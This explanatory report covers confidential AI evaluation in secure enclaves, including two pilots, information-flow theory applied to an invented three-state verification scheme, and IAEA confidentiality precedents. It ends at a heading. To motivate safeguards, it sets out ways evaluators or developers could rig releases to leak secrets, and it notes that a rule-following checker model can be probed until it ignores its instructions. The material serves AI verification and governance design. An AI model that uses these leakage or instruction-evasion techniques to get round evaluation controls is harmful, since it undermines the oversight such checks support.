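# Agreeing in advance what a confidential AI evaluation may reveal, and releasing the result under joint signature

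## Secret models, secret tests and the result that leaves the enclave

A confidential AI evaluation tests a model without revealing the questions to the model's owner or the model to the questions' owner. Both parties send their material, encrypted, into an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment, or TEE), which is a hardware-isolated computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The model answers the questions inside, and only a result comes out. Companies and government institutes tried this with a toy example in 2024 and with a commercial model in 2026. Researchers who work on arms-control-style agreements for AI have proposed much the same arrangement for states.

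The result of a confidential evaluation can be the single word "pass", a table of scores, or the full text of every answer, and each reveals something different about the model and the questions. So two parties that distrust each other have to agree before the test on what the result will contain, and run software that releases only that. If they want anyone else to believe the result, they probably also both have to sign it.

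### What each side wants to keep secret

The developer side is the company or state that owns the model, and the evaluator side is the party that owns the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use sets to describe the conflict between the two sides. P_M is the information the model owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is the information the owner needs from the evaluator. If P_M and R_E overlap, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. If P_E and R_M also overlap, the two sides have a mutual privacy problem. "Information" here includes facts, access to models and datasets, and assurances, such as an assurance that what the other side handed over is accurate.

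Developers' first concern is protecting the weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars and note growing concern about weight theft as a matter of national security. Developers also guard the architecture, the training methods and data, the way the model uses extra computation when it answers, and the details of its safeguards, since someone who knows how a safeguard works can get round it more easily. The version number can be sensitive too, but the evaluator needs to know which version it tested, because a developer might want to show it one version and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using an arbitrary identifier that tells versions apart and reveals nothing else about them.

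Evaluators have two reasons to hide their questions. The first is that a model trained on the questions will score well for the wrong reason. This contamination is common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. The second reason is that questions about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves.

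Without an enclave, either the evaluator must reveal its test or the developer must reveal its model. If the evaluator sends its questions through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives them in plain text, and only a contract and a promise not to keep logs prevent it from using them in its next training run. If the developer sends its weights to the evaluator, the developer bears the risk instead. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

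Even if the parties solve all of that, the result still carries information about both secrets. A score on a biology test shows the evaluators how capable the model is in biology, which a developer that is a state may not want a rival to learn. A developer that learns which questions, or even just which topics, its model failed has a hint about what to train on before the next test. Evaluators also like to see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, because they then need fewer runs for a statistically sound result. But developers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, because outsiders can use them to infer details of the architecture.

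### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The common formula SHA-256 produces hashes of 64 characters. If one character of the file changes, the hash is completely different, and for a sound formula nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check that they hold the same file by comparing their hashes.

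A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed the message and that the message has not changed since. To learn who holds the private key, the checker also needs a certificate, which is a statement, signed by someone the checker already trusts, that the key belongs to a certain person or machine.

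Enclave hardware combines the two. Intel and AMD sell processors with this feature, and NVIDIA's H100 extends it to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. Trask and colleagues describe the mechanism. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys. To keep data secret, the chip creates a separate key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An operator who pulled out the memory modules would find only encrypted data.

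As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The resulting hash of the enclave's software is its measurement. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that reports this measurement. A careful user goes through several steps before sending anything secret:

1. The user sends a fresh random number and requires it to reappear in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
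2. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
3. The user compares the reported measurement with the one that the agreed software ought to give.
4. If everything matches, the user opens an encrypted connection with a key that the attestation itself contains, so that the data can go only to the enclave that produced it.

Users still have to take some things on trust. The operator and the chip manufacturer could defeat the protection together, and the lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so users have to rely on Intel's or AMD's assurances about them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to grant evaluation, identifies a further dependency on an up-to-date list of expected measurements.

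The larger gap is in step 3. A matching measurement shows which program the enclave is running, but that program may be unsafe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave whose software includes a remote-login server with the firewall off. An administrator could log in and change the code after the hardware had signed the measurement. The software could also simply copy the user's data to the outside, and the measurement would still match. Users therefore need to read the source code and have a way to confirm, through reproducible builds, that it produces that measurement.

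For a very simple computation, reading the code is enough. In the standard textbook case, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks the attestation and sends in their balance. An AI evaluation is harder because the code may itself be a trade secret, such as the developer's code for running the model or the evaluator's scoring method. Trask and colleagues propose that each party may black out parts of its code if the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. They reason that any secret method breaks down into elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that are not secret.

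That guards against hidden code sending data out on its own. But the result is supposed to leave the enclave, and its contents depend on the release code, the part of the program that writes it. The parties' agreement about the result takes effect in this code.

### Two pilots

The 2024 pilot paired Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI). The software came from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, an open-source framework that lets researchers compute on data they cannot see. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for AISI's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.

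Each organization kept its asset on its own server, next to a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mocks and submitted it with explicit policies on inputs, outputs and running conditions. Reviewers on both sides read the code and could check the enclave's attestation themselves. They approved and signed everything that would run. The enclave then fetched the real assets, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher who started the process, and shut down.

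With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds waiting for the transfer and the computation, and the remaining 27 minutes or so reaching agreement over five rows of public data. This seems to be the main finding of the pilot. The pilot could not show that either side would trust the method with a real secret, because neither side used one and the outside researcher could see the model's full design.

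Two years later, on 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model in this way, this time with real secrets. In one test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In the other test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts for eliciting content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

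Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer side gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, the evaluator side gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and the two confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party gets a single privilege, which is that it can switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation.
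4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions to develop against.
5. Each uploads its secret material and its code, with parts blacked out if it wishes.
6. Each reads what it may of the other's code, with an attestation that the hidden parts call only permitted functions, and approves it.
7. Once both approvals are in, the enclave runs the code and releases the result. The parties choose who receives it, one of them or both, when they submit the code.

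The paper is unclear about who received what in the AVERI test. Its diagram of the method shows "aggregate metrics" going to the evaluator, but its account of the experiment describes AVERI decrypting the prompts and outputs, and AVERI staff judging the outputs. Most likely, the model's full responses left the enclave in a form only AVERI could read, and people scored them afterwards. This is consistent with OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, according to which Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

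Hundreds of complete responses reveal far more about a model than a metric such as a percentage does. Google gave up little, since the public can already query Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A state with an undisclosed model would give up more, so an agreement to release "the result" would be too vague for it to sign.

The paper reports several limitations. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some proprietary code remained. The parties could not inspect all of it or restrict it to the list of permitted functions, which AVERI knew and accepted. The source code and measurements of the enclave's operating system are public, but outsiders cannot rebuild individual versions and get the same hash, because the build process uses private signing keys as an input. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

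These limits add up because Google was both the developer side and the cloud operator. An enclave is usually considered secure because the operator and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break it. Here the operator also vouched for the attestation and owned code that nobody else had fully read, so the evaluators relied on Google's good faith for much of the guarantee. That may be reasonable between a company and a nonprofit that work together willingly, but it would hardly be enough between rival states. The pilot also ran on a machine with a single H100, while the largest models need many GPUs working together. Trask and colleagues had warned in the earlier write-up that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could leak information about the model.

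In both pilots, all the approvals come before the run. In 2024 both sides signed the code, and in 2026 both approved it. Neither account describes a step in which the two parties sign the result, though there was no particular reason to include one. The 2026 paper reports no scores. If AVERI had published one, readers would have had only AVERI's word for it, and Google could have disputed it without contradicting anything it had signed.

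*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a result that outsiders can check. In its design, the enclave runs the benchmark, attests the result and publishes it to a public registry, where the model's users can look it up. The hardware's signature ties an output to a program, but it doesn't show whether the developer and the evaluator both accept that the program, model and test were the right ones. A joint signature from the two parties would show that they do.

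### Why states would want such a result

Proposals for international agreements on AI face this problem. A state will be reluctant to hold back its own AI development if it cannot tell whether others are doing the same. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break the task of checking compliance into subgoals, one of which includes verified evaluation results. Their example is a rule that developers must test a frontier model for how much it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before they deploy it at scale. They want the checks to protect models, data and code from theft. They also caution that verifying that a score is below some limit does not show that the test measures the danger.

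Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using enclaves for this purpose, since an enclave could run only code that both states have approved and give neither access to the other's secrets. They add that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. This reservation is serious because the opponent in this setting is a well-resourced state, and better rules about the result would not make an insecure chip secure.

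The test questions are as sensitive as the model. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities draw on information that bears on national security, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists leaks of this information to the other side among the risks of cooperation. The paper still identifies research on verification mechanisms as one of the more suitable areas for rivals to work on together. One of its precedents, the Open Skies Treaty, similarly settles in advance how much detail an observer can see. States fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with agreed sensors of fixed resolution, and the observed state may inspect the aircraft before takeoff.

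### The example: State A, State B and State C

The rest of this report uses one invented example. State A owns a secret AI model. State B owns 400 secret questions, 100 in each of four domains: biology, chemistry, nuclear and cyber. Once a quarter for two years, an enclave runs B's questions on A's model, for a total of eight rounds. A and B want a third state, C, to be able to check the published results. C is the outside checker, meaning that it took no part in the test and sees only what A and B publish. A journalist or a citizen could also fill this role.

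A worries that eight consecutive results will show a rival how its model is progressing in each domain. B worries that its questions reveal which steps its own weapons experts consider difficult, and that the questions will be slow and expensive to replace if they leak. B must also consider that A could change the model between rounds and watch how the result changes. If A trains on a topic it suspects is in the test and the chemistry score rises, A has learned something about the questions without seeing any of them.

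C may suspect that A submitted a weaker model than the one it uses, that B chose easy or impossible questions, or that the two agreed on a convenient number. C took no part in the code review and never connected to the enclave, so it can check only what A and B put in the published record.

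## Writing the release policy: what may leave, who decides, where and when

Before the first round, State A and State B need to agree on a release policy, a set of rules on which outputs may leave the enclave, who may receive them, when, and who must approve the release. Computer scientists who study how programs leak secrets have precisely defined such rules and collected examples of policies that look safe but fail.

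### Why a useful evaluation has to give something away

The strictest rule is noninterference, under which nothing an observer sees depends on the secrets. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers say a program satisfies noninterference if the observer cannot tell apart any two runs whose starting states differ only in things the observer cannot see.

Write R(m, q) for whatever leaves the enclave when the model is m and the set of questions is q. State C knows neither secret, so noninterference towards C means:

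R(m, q) = R(m′, q′) for all models m and m′ and all sets of questions q and q′

Only a constant result satisfies this condition, so the enclave could print "pass" every quarter without running the model. The condition is weaker for a party that already knows one of the secrets, but it still rules out any useful test. B knows the questions, so the condition for B only requires that R(m, q) = R(m′, q), meaning every model gets the same result on B's test. For A, it only requires that R(m, q) = R(m, q′), meaning A's model gets the same result whatever B asks.

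Many ordinary programs fail noninterference too, as Sabelfeld and Myers point out. A password checker reveals to an intruder that a guess was wrong, and a program that publishes a company's average salary reveals something about the salaries. These programs need declassification, the deliberate release of some information that depends on secrets. In *Type-based Declassification for Free*, Ngo, Naumann and Rezk (2019) write a declassification policy as a list that pairs each secret input with the function of it that the program may release. In one example, observers may learn only whether a secret number is odd or even. A secret with no function next to it stays secret. A and B should probably adopt the same default, so that anything they forgot to discuss stays inside the enclave.

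### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, sort definitions of deliberate release along four dimensions: what information a program releases, who releases it, where in the system and when. A policy that covers only one of these can fail through another. Their example is a rule that a purchase may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number. The rule leaves open who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones at each purchase and soon have the whole number. Similarly, if B may request the score for one domain each quarter, it could get all four from A within a year.

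A first draft for A and B might look like this:

| Dimension | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| What | The exact percentage of the 400 questions that the model answers correctly |
| Who | A and B both approve the run; A, B and the public receive the result |
| Where | Every output passes through the release code |
| When | Once a quarter for eight quarters, after the run has finished |

The lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* contain a similar table, with 14 entries, for a poker program of about 4,500 lines whose players do not trust each other. One entry lets a player reveal their secret encryption key at the verification stage. An AI evaluation is unlikely to need fewer entries than a poker program, so the draft above is almost certainly too short.

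The "what" clause has to state a formula and when it applies. Lux and Mantel (2009) found that proposals with similar notation for "what" differed significantly in meaning. In delimited release, for instance, a permission refers to the values the secrets had when the program started. A and B should therefore write "the 400 questions as B submitted them", so that nobody can swap the questions during the run.

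The parties have to agree who starts a run, who approves it and who receives the result. Both sides have to approve each run because the result depends on secrets of both. The policy should list the recipients, as treaty bodies have to do for their monitoring data, and state what each recipient may pass on. Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, call a flow "time-transitive" if information goes from one party to another through a middleman, although the policy never allows the direct transfer. Some formal definitions treat such flows as secure and others don't, so if A lets B see a figure that C must not see, a rule that permits B to see it does not necessarily stop B from passing it to C.

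Under the "where" clause, information from the secrets may leave only through the release code. This rule covers log files, error messages and usage statistics as well as the score. The parties can therefore concentrate their checking on one small piece of code.

"When" can refer to a date or to an event. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a seller who releases a software key only after confirming payment. With eight rounds, A and B also need to know what each result adds to the earlier ones. Broberg and colleagues define security by comparing the possibilities an observer can rule out before and after a release. The difference must be within what the policy allows at that moment. In the fifth quarter, B still remembers the first four results, so the parties have to judge the fifth alongside them and count what all eight reveal together.

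### An average that gives away one chosen fact

Delimited release is Sabelfeld and Myers's way of making the "what" clause exact. The parties name a function f of the secrets, and an observer may learn the value of f and nothing more. In the notation of the evaluation:

if f(m, q) = f(m′, q′), then R(m, q) = R(m′, q′)

So if two combinations of model and questions give the same score, everything that leaves the enclave has to be the same too.

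Sabelfeld and Myers use the example of an average salary to show what this rules out. An attacker changes the program to overwrite every salary with one employee's before computing the average. The line that publishes the average is unchanged, but it now publishes that employee's pay. Suppose a company has two employees, who earn 2 and 3 in one case and 3 and 2 in the other. The true average is 2.5 both times, so the output should be the same, but the attacker's program prints 2 in the first case and 3 in the second, so it fails the test.

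B can do much the same without touching the program. Suppose B wants to know whether A trained its model on a particular classified document. B writes 400 rewordings of one question that only a reader of the document could answer. The enclave then publishes a percentage close to 100 or close to 0, which gives B its answer. A's officials approved a seemingly harmless average over 400 questions, and they cannot see that the questions are all versions of the same one.

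B can even learn several facts at once. It picks eight questions and includes 1 copy of the first, 2 of the second, 4 of the third, and so on up to 128 of the eighth, for a total of 255. It fills the other 145 places with questions that have no right answer. If the model treats all copies of a question alike, each number of correct answers from 0 to 255 corresponds to exactly one combination of right and wrong. B can then work out from the exact percentage which of the eight questions the model got right.

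Delimited release does not catch this, because the program publishes exactly the function that the parties agreed on and B did its rigging before the program started. A needs a separate protection against an evaluator that steers the release.

### Keeping either side from steering the release

*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the property of the same name. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) says that under this property, attackers should not be able to affect what information a system releases or whether it releases any. An attacker who interferes with the system then learns no more than one who only watches. The paper's simplest example is a program that publishes a secret z if a switch x is on. The program lacks the property if an attacker can flip x or copy another secret into z.

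Taken strictly, robust declassification rules out every evaluation in which the evaluator writes the questions, because the questions affect what is released. Myers and colleagues relax the rule for such cases by letting the program treat untrusted data as trusted from a marked point, called an endorsement. A's protection then depends entirely on the checks that B's questions must pass before the endorsement, and A cannot read the questions.

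Several checks are possible. B can submit all its questions before seeing any results and use the same ones in all eight rounds. The enclave can confirm that each domain has 100 questions and reject near-duplicates. It can also draw the questions at random from a larger pool, so that B can't control how many copies of a question appear. These checks can still fail, because B could write 400 questions that look different but all depend on the same fact. Software would probably miss that, so A may want an expert accepted by both states to read the questions.

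The parties should also fix the pass mark in advance. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an electronic wallet that reveals only whether the balance covers a price. An attacker who can set a series of prices can learn the whole balance bit by bit. Similarly, if the enclave published only pass or fail but B could choose the pass mark each quarter, B could halve the range of possible scores with each result. If the model did not change, eight quarters would narrow the 401 possible scores, from 0 to 400 correct answers, to at most two.

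A can also influence what the release reveals, since it supplies the model and the code that runs it. If that code keeps memory between questions, A could make the model answer everything wrong as soon as a question mentions a certain compound. A could then infer from a score near zero that the compound is in the test. A might accept one strange result in eight quarters to learn this. B should insist that the enclave restart the model from the same state for each question. Even then, A could train the model to fail on any question that mentions the compound and see the small drop in an exact score.

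### Conditions that give themselves away

An exception to the publication schedule can reveal the result it was meant to protect. Suppose the policy includes the clause "The enclave publishes the score each quarter, unless the chemistry score is above the danger limit, in which case A and B first consult in private." If nothing appears in the third quarter, C knows that the chemistry score was above the limit, which is perhaps the most sensitive fact in the arrangement.

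Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a program with the same flaw. It publishes one value if a secret number is zero and another if it is not. The programmer has permission to publish both values, but an observer who can tell which one appeared also learns whether the secret number was zero. Under one of the definitions they survey, the program is secure only if the programmer separately declares the result of the zero test as a release. In a second example, the program publishes nothing new, but the observer can see whether a release took place and so learns the secret condition.

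A and B can repair the clause in two ways. They can list "whether the chemistry score is above the limit" among the permitted outputs and accept that everyone will learn it. Or they can make every outcome look the same from outside, with the same fields, length and hour of publication, and consult in private without delaying publication. Letting A veto the result after seeing it has the same problem, since A would presumably veto only bad results.

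A policy might let B choose each quarter between the overall score and one domain's score, but not have both. Sabelfeld and Myers admit that delimited release cannot express such an either-or rule, because the definition treats every listed release as permitted. An additional rule can limit B to one of the two, but A should list only options it could tolerate B seeing together.

How long a run takes can also reveal a condition. Myers and colleagues leave timing out of their definition, so a run that takes an hour longer when the model reasons at length would still count as robust. Askarov and Myers object that earlier definitions of robust declassification automatically held for any program that never finishes, even if it released information improperly while it ran. Formal guarantees of this kind would therefore not cover a run that hangs halfway, and the parties need to write a rule for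 that case themselves.

### Four sanity checks

Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for testing formal definitions of secure release. A drafter can also apply them to a written policy.

- **Semantic consistency.** Replacing a part of the program that releases nothing with an equivalent part does not change whether the program is secure. If A installs a different library that computes the same answers, the verdict on the release should stay the same. Where timing matters, the new part has to run at the same speed as well.
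- **Conservativity.** Without any declared releases, security means noninterference. A and B can test this by crossing out every permitted output in their draft. If the remaining text still allows something to leave, such as "routine technical data", the draft has a hole.
- **Monotonicity of release.** Adding a permission to a secure program cannot make it insecure. This sounds trivial, but policies that refer to releases themselves can break it. Under the rule "the domain scores may appear only if nothing else does", an empty status message would turn a permitted release into a violation.
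- **Non-occlusion.** A permitted release must not mask another leak.

Non-occlusion is the most important of these for A and B. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a naive policy that shows why. Under this policy, a program is secure if any two runs either look the same or include at least one declared release. The policy passes the other three tests but is worthless, because a single declared release permits every other leak. A contract that keeps everything confidential "except as necessary to report the result" has nearly the same flaw.

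Delimited release fails non-occlusion, as Sabelfeld and Sands show with a program that has permission to publish the hash of a password. The program publishes the hash and then the password. Under the definition, this is secure as long as no other password has the same hash, because the hash then determines the password, even though nobody can in practice recover the password from the hash. A and B will probably want to publish a hash of the questions so that C can tell whether B changed them between rounds. If that hash is on the list of permitted outputs, the release code could print all 400 questions and still satisfy the definition of delimited release.

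The release code could also leak data in cruder ways. It might print the score as 72.250013 instead of 72.25, with part of a question encoded in the last digits. Or it might print a correct result and then send out the model's answers. Sabelfeld and Sands call a leak after the last permitted release a trailing attack. Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Localized Delimited Release* combines the "what" and "where" dimensions to prevent this kind of laundering. For A and B, this means specifying the result down to its number of digits, letting only one place in the code print it, and shutting down the enclave immediately afterwards.

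### A plan that both sides sign

"Auditor in a box", a 2026 software prototype, is meant to support this kind of drafting. An open-source language model runs in an enclave and carries out steps that two parties have agreed on. The parties write a plan listing the inputs, steps and outputs, and both sign it. Each step is either a short Python program, which they sign word for word, or a call to a named open model with written rules it must follow. The steps form three stages: checking what comes in, answering the query and checking what goes out.

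In the worked example, a user uploads a batch of her chat messages. An AI company may ask only what percentage of them concern work and what percentage are personal. A language model first checks the company's wording against the agreed policy, and the enclave stops if the wording goes beyond it. Otherwise the model sorts the messages. A fixed program then scans the output for personal details and enforces a minimum group size of three, so no count can single out one or two conversations. After a last check against the policy, the company receives only the totals.

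A group minimum helps here because the user supplies the messages and the company cannot rig them. It would not help A, since 400 copies of one question would pass a minimum of three. The minimum can also leak information, because a company that receives nothing may be able to infer that one of the groups was too small.

The checks by a language model are weaker. A and B can read a formula and agree on what it does, but they can only estimate how a model will apply a written rule to data that neither has seen in full. The model is also public, so either side can practise on its own copy until it finds an input that makes the model ignore its instructions. The developers suggest choosing at random among several models at run time and letting each side add a private filter in front. They get a firmer guarantee from the output stage, where ordinary code can limit the release to a single bit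 per run, whatever happened earlier. A and B should probably also use ordinary code for the final check on what is released.

The developers also let a party appeal if it thinks the model has wrongly flagged it. The party can submit a correction or propose a second question, which the enclave evaluates under rules that both sides have signed. A public ledger records every appeal, successful or not, so others can see when a party keeps trying small variations until one works.

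They compare agreeing on a plan to negotiating a contract, where one side drafts, the other edits, and both need good tools. They admit that nobody determined to break the prototype's guarantees has tested it. In the public demo, anyone can sign in as both parties and see both parties' data. The prototype is a useful model for the form of a release policy, but it provides no evidence about how such a policy would hold up between hostile states.

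### A checklist of clauses

For A and B, a complete policy would cover at least these points:

1. **Inputs.** Hashes identify the model, the 400 questions and all code that will run. B submits its questions before it sees any result.
2. **Permitted outputs.** An output schema lists every field of the result and the values each field may take, including the number of digits. Anything not on the list stays inside.
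3. **Checks on the questions.** The enclave confirms 100 distinct questions per domain, and the policy names any expert who may read them.
4. **Checks on the model.** The enclave restarts the model from the same state for each question.
5. **Approval.** Both sides sign before each run. Neither can withdraw its approval once the run has started.
6. **Recipients.** A and B receive the result at the same moment, and the public receives it on a stated date. The policy states what each recipient may pass on.
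7. **Way out.** Only the release code can send anything out. The enclave shuts down after the release and destroys its keys.
8. **Timing.** The result appears at a fixed hour, however long the run took.
9. **Conditions.** Any condition on a release depends only on public facts or appears among the permitted outputs.
10. **Failed runs.** The enclave releases the fixed words "no result" and no reason, because a message such as "question 217 is too long" would reveal something about the test. The policy sets the number of repeat runs, and the parties look for the fault with mock data. The side that rents the enclave can always switch it off, so the record should show every attempt.
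11. **Disputes.** A side that doubts a result can ask for a second check inside the enclave, under rules that both have signed in advance.
12. **Changes.** The policy states who can amend it and how. No amendment applies to a run that has already taken place.
13. **Public statements.** Each side may repeat the published result and an explanation that both have agreed on, and may state that it disputes the result. Neither may add anything else. If B's minister remarked that A's model had struggled with "the questions that matter", A would learn something about the test that the enclave never released. To make silence uninformative, both governments should decline all further questions, including the harmless ones.

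## How the IAEA and the test-ban organization decide who sees monitoring data

Clause 6 of the checklist requires A and B to name everyone who will receive the result. Two organizations in Vienna have long experience deciding who sees the information they collect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It keeps most of what it learns confidential and publishes short conclusions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions. It gives the raw data to its member states, which draw their own conclusions.

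### The IAEA's confidentiality rule

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping the IAEA uses to account for their nuclear material. The IAEA's template for NPT safeguards agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153.

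Paragraph 5 of the template bars the IAEA from publishing anything it learns through safeguards or communicating it "to any State, organization or person", with two exceptions. The IAEA may give specific information about a state to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only to the extent necessary for the IAEA to do its job. It may also publish summarized information about nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree.

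Earlier agreements gave states less control over summaries. Under the IAEA's 1968 rules, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Board could decide on its own to publish summarized lists of safeguarded items. It needed the states' consent only to publish additional information.

Paragraph 5 does much more to keep a state's information from the public than from the Board. If A accepted the same rule for its model, the 35 governments on the Board, probably including some rivals, could read specific information about the model whenever the agency thought they needed it.

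The template also limits the information the IAEA may require to the minimum it needs. A state can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive nuclear facility designs on the state's own premises. The state then doesn't have to hand the designs over, but it must keep them available in case the IAEA wants to look again. This is perhaps the closest the IAEA's rules come to an enclave, except that inspectors remember what they have read. A should likewise keep an exact copy of every model it submits, so that the enclave can repeat a test if B disputes the result.

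Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA access to more information and more places. Article 15 of the 1997 model text contains a parallel duty of confidentiality, which requires the IAEA to maintain a stringent regime against disclosure. The regime must include rules for handling confidential information, staff employment conditions and a procedure for alleged breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically. The checklist for A and B lacks a procedure for alleged breaches and needs one.

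### From a restricted report to a public statement

Each year, the IAEA's Director General gives the Board a restricted report on safeguards in all states. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) has a request on its first page for the Board to take note of the whole report and authorize the public release of two parts, the Safeguards Statement and a background section with a summary. The request does not cover the later chapters or the appendix with data on each state. The Board discussed the report for 2025 in June 2026, when Australia commented on it in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

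The Statement for 2019 covers 183 states in less than two pages. It sorts most of them by type of agreement and by how much the IAEA was able to establish:

| States | What the IAEA found | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 69 with a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol | No indication of diversion, and none of undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
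| 62 with the same agreements | No indication of diversion, but the evaluation of undeclared material was still going on | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 44 with a comprehensive agreement only | No indication of diversion | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |

The remaining eight were five nuclear-weapon states and three states with older-type agreements. The IAEA could draw no conclusion about another ten NPT members, which had not yet brought the required agreement into force.

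The difference between "all" and "declared" material matters for A and B because an enclave tests only the model that A submits, which corresponds to declared material. Even a perfect result proves nothing about a stronger model that A has not submitted. The IAEA needs wider access to rule out undeclared material, and C would need similar access to rule out undeclared models. Until C has it, the published result should refer to "the submitted model", not "A's AI".

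The IAEA also withholds a conclusion when its access is too limited. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends many of the usual procedures; the original 1974 version suspended most of them. In 2025 the IAEA stated that it could no longer draw a conclusion for states still using the original version. Withholding a conclusion is better than giving such states a weak "pass". A and B use the fixed words "no result" for failed runs, and they could use the same words if one side refuses a check that the policy requires.

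Under paragraph 30 of the template, the technical conclusion of an inspection is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area over a specific period, with the limits of accuracy. The public Statement omits these figures, so outsiders cannot recalculate its conclusions.

If an international agency tested A's model on B's questions in the same way and published only the sentence "We found no indication that the model exceeds the chemistry limit", the public would learn very little about either secret. But C would have to trust the agency's staff to be competent, honest and independent of both governments. A and B would have to trust the staff too, because they would see the questions and the answers. The IAEA's template eases this problem by letting a state object to individual inspectors, though the Board can take up the matter if a state keeps refusing. With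 an enclave, A and B need much less trust in people, but they have to trust the chip and the code.

### When restricted information travels further

The report for 2019 is marked "For official use only", but the website Arms Control Law hosts a copy, so somebody with access evidently passed it on. According to the summary, which doesn't name the country, the IAEA could no longer draw its broader conclusion for "one State". The copy contains highlights and notes by Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, and one note on that page reads "LIBYA", apparently identifying the state. Leaving out a name protects little when only one state is affected and informed readers know the previous year's list.

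An enclave can avoid this kind of leak because A and B don't need a restricted report that is longer than the public one. If the release code prints only the agreed fields, no government office holds a fuller version that somebody could pass on. This is probably an enclave's greatest advantage over the IAEA's model, and A and B would lose it if they let the enclave produce a "confidential annex" for officials.

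Disputes over compliance tend to produce such an annex. In June 2026, the Director General sent a report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), to the Board and, in parallel, to the United Nations Security Council. It is far more detailed than the yearly Statement. The report quotes a letter in which Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the conditions that attacks had created, and it gives the dates of requests and replies about access to a particular facility. Anyone can read it on the website Iran Watch.

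Iran objected to the report's content. Its ambassador Reza Najafi told the Board in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer* (Najafi, 2026) that Iran had set out its comments and reservations in an explanatory note, issued as a separate IAEA document. A state that disputes a finding has a formal way to reply, but a detailed reply may reveal more about its programme. A and B should expect the same pressure to disclose. If B's minister claims that A's model is dangerous, A will want to publish whatever refutes the claim. Clause 13 of the checklist forbids both the claim and the reply.

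### The test-ban treaty's opposite rule

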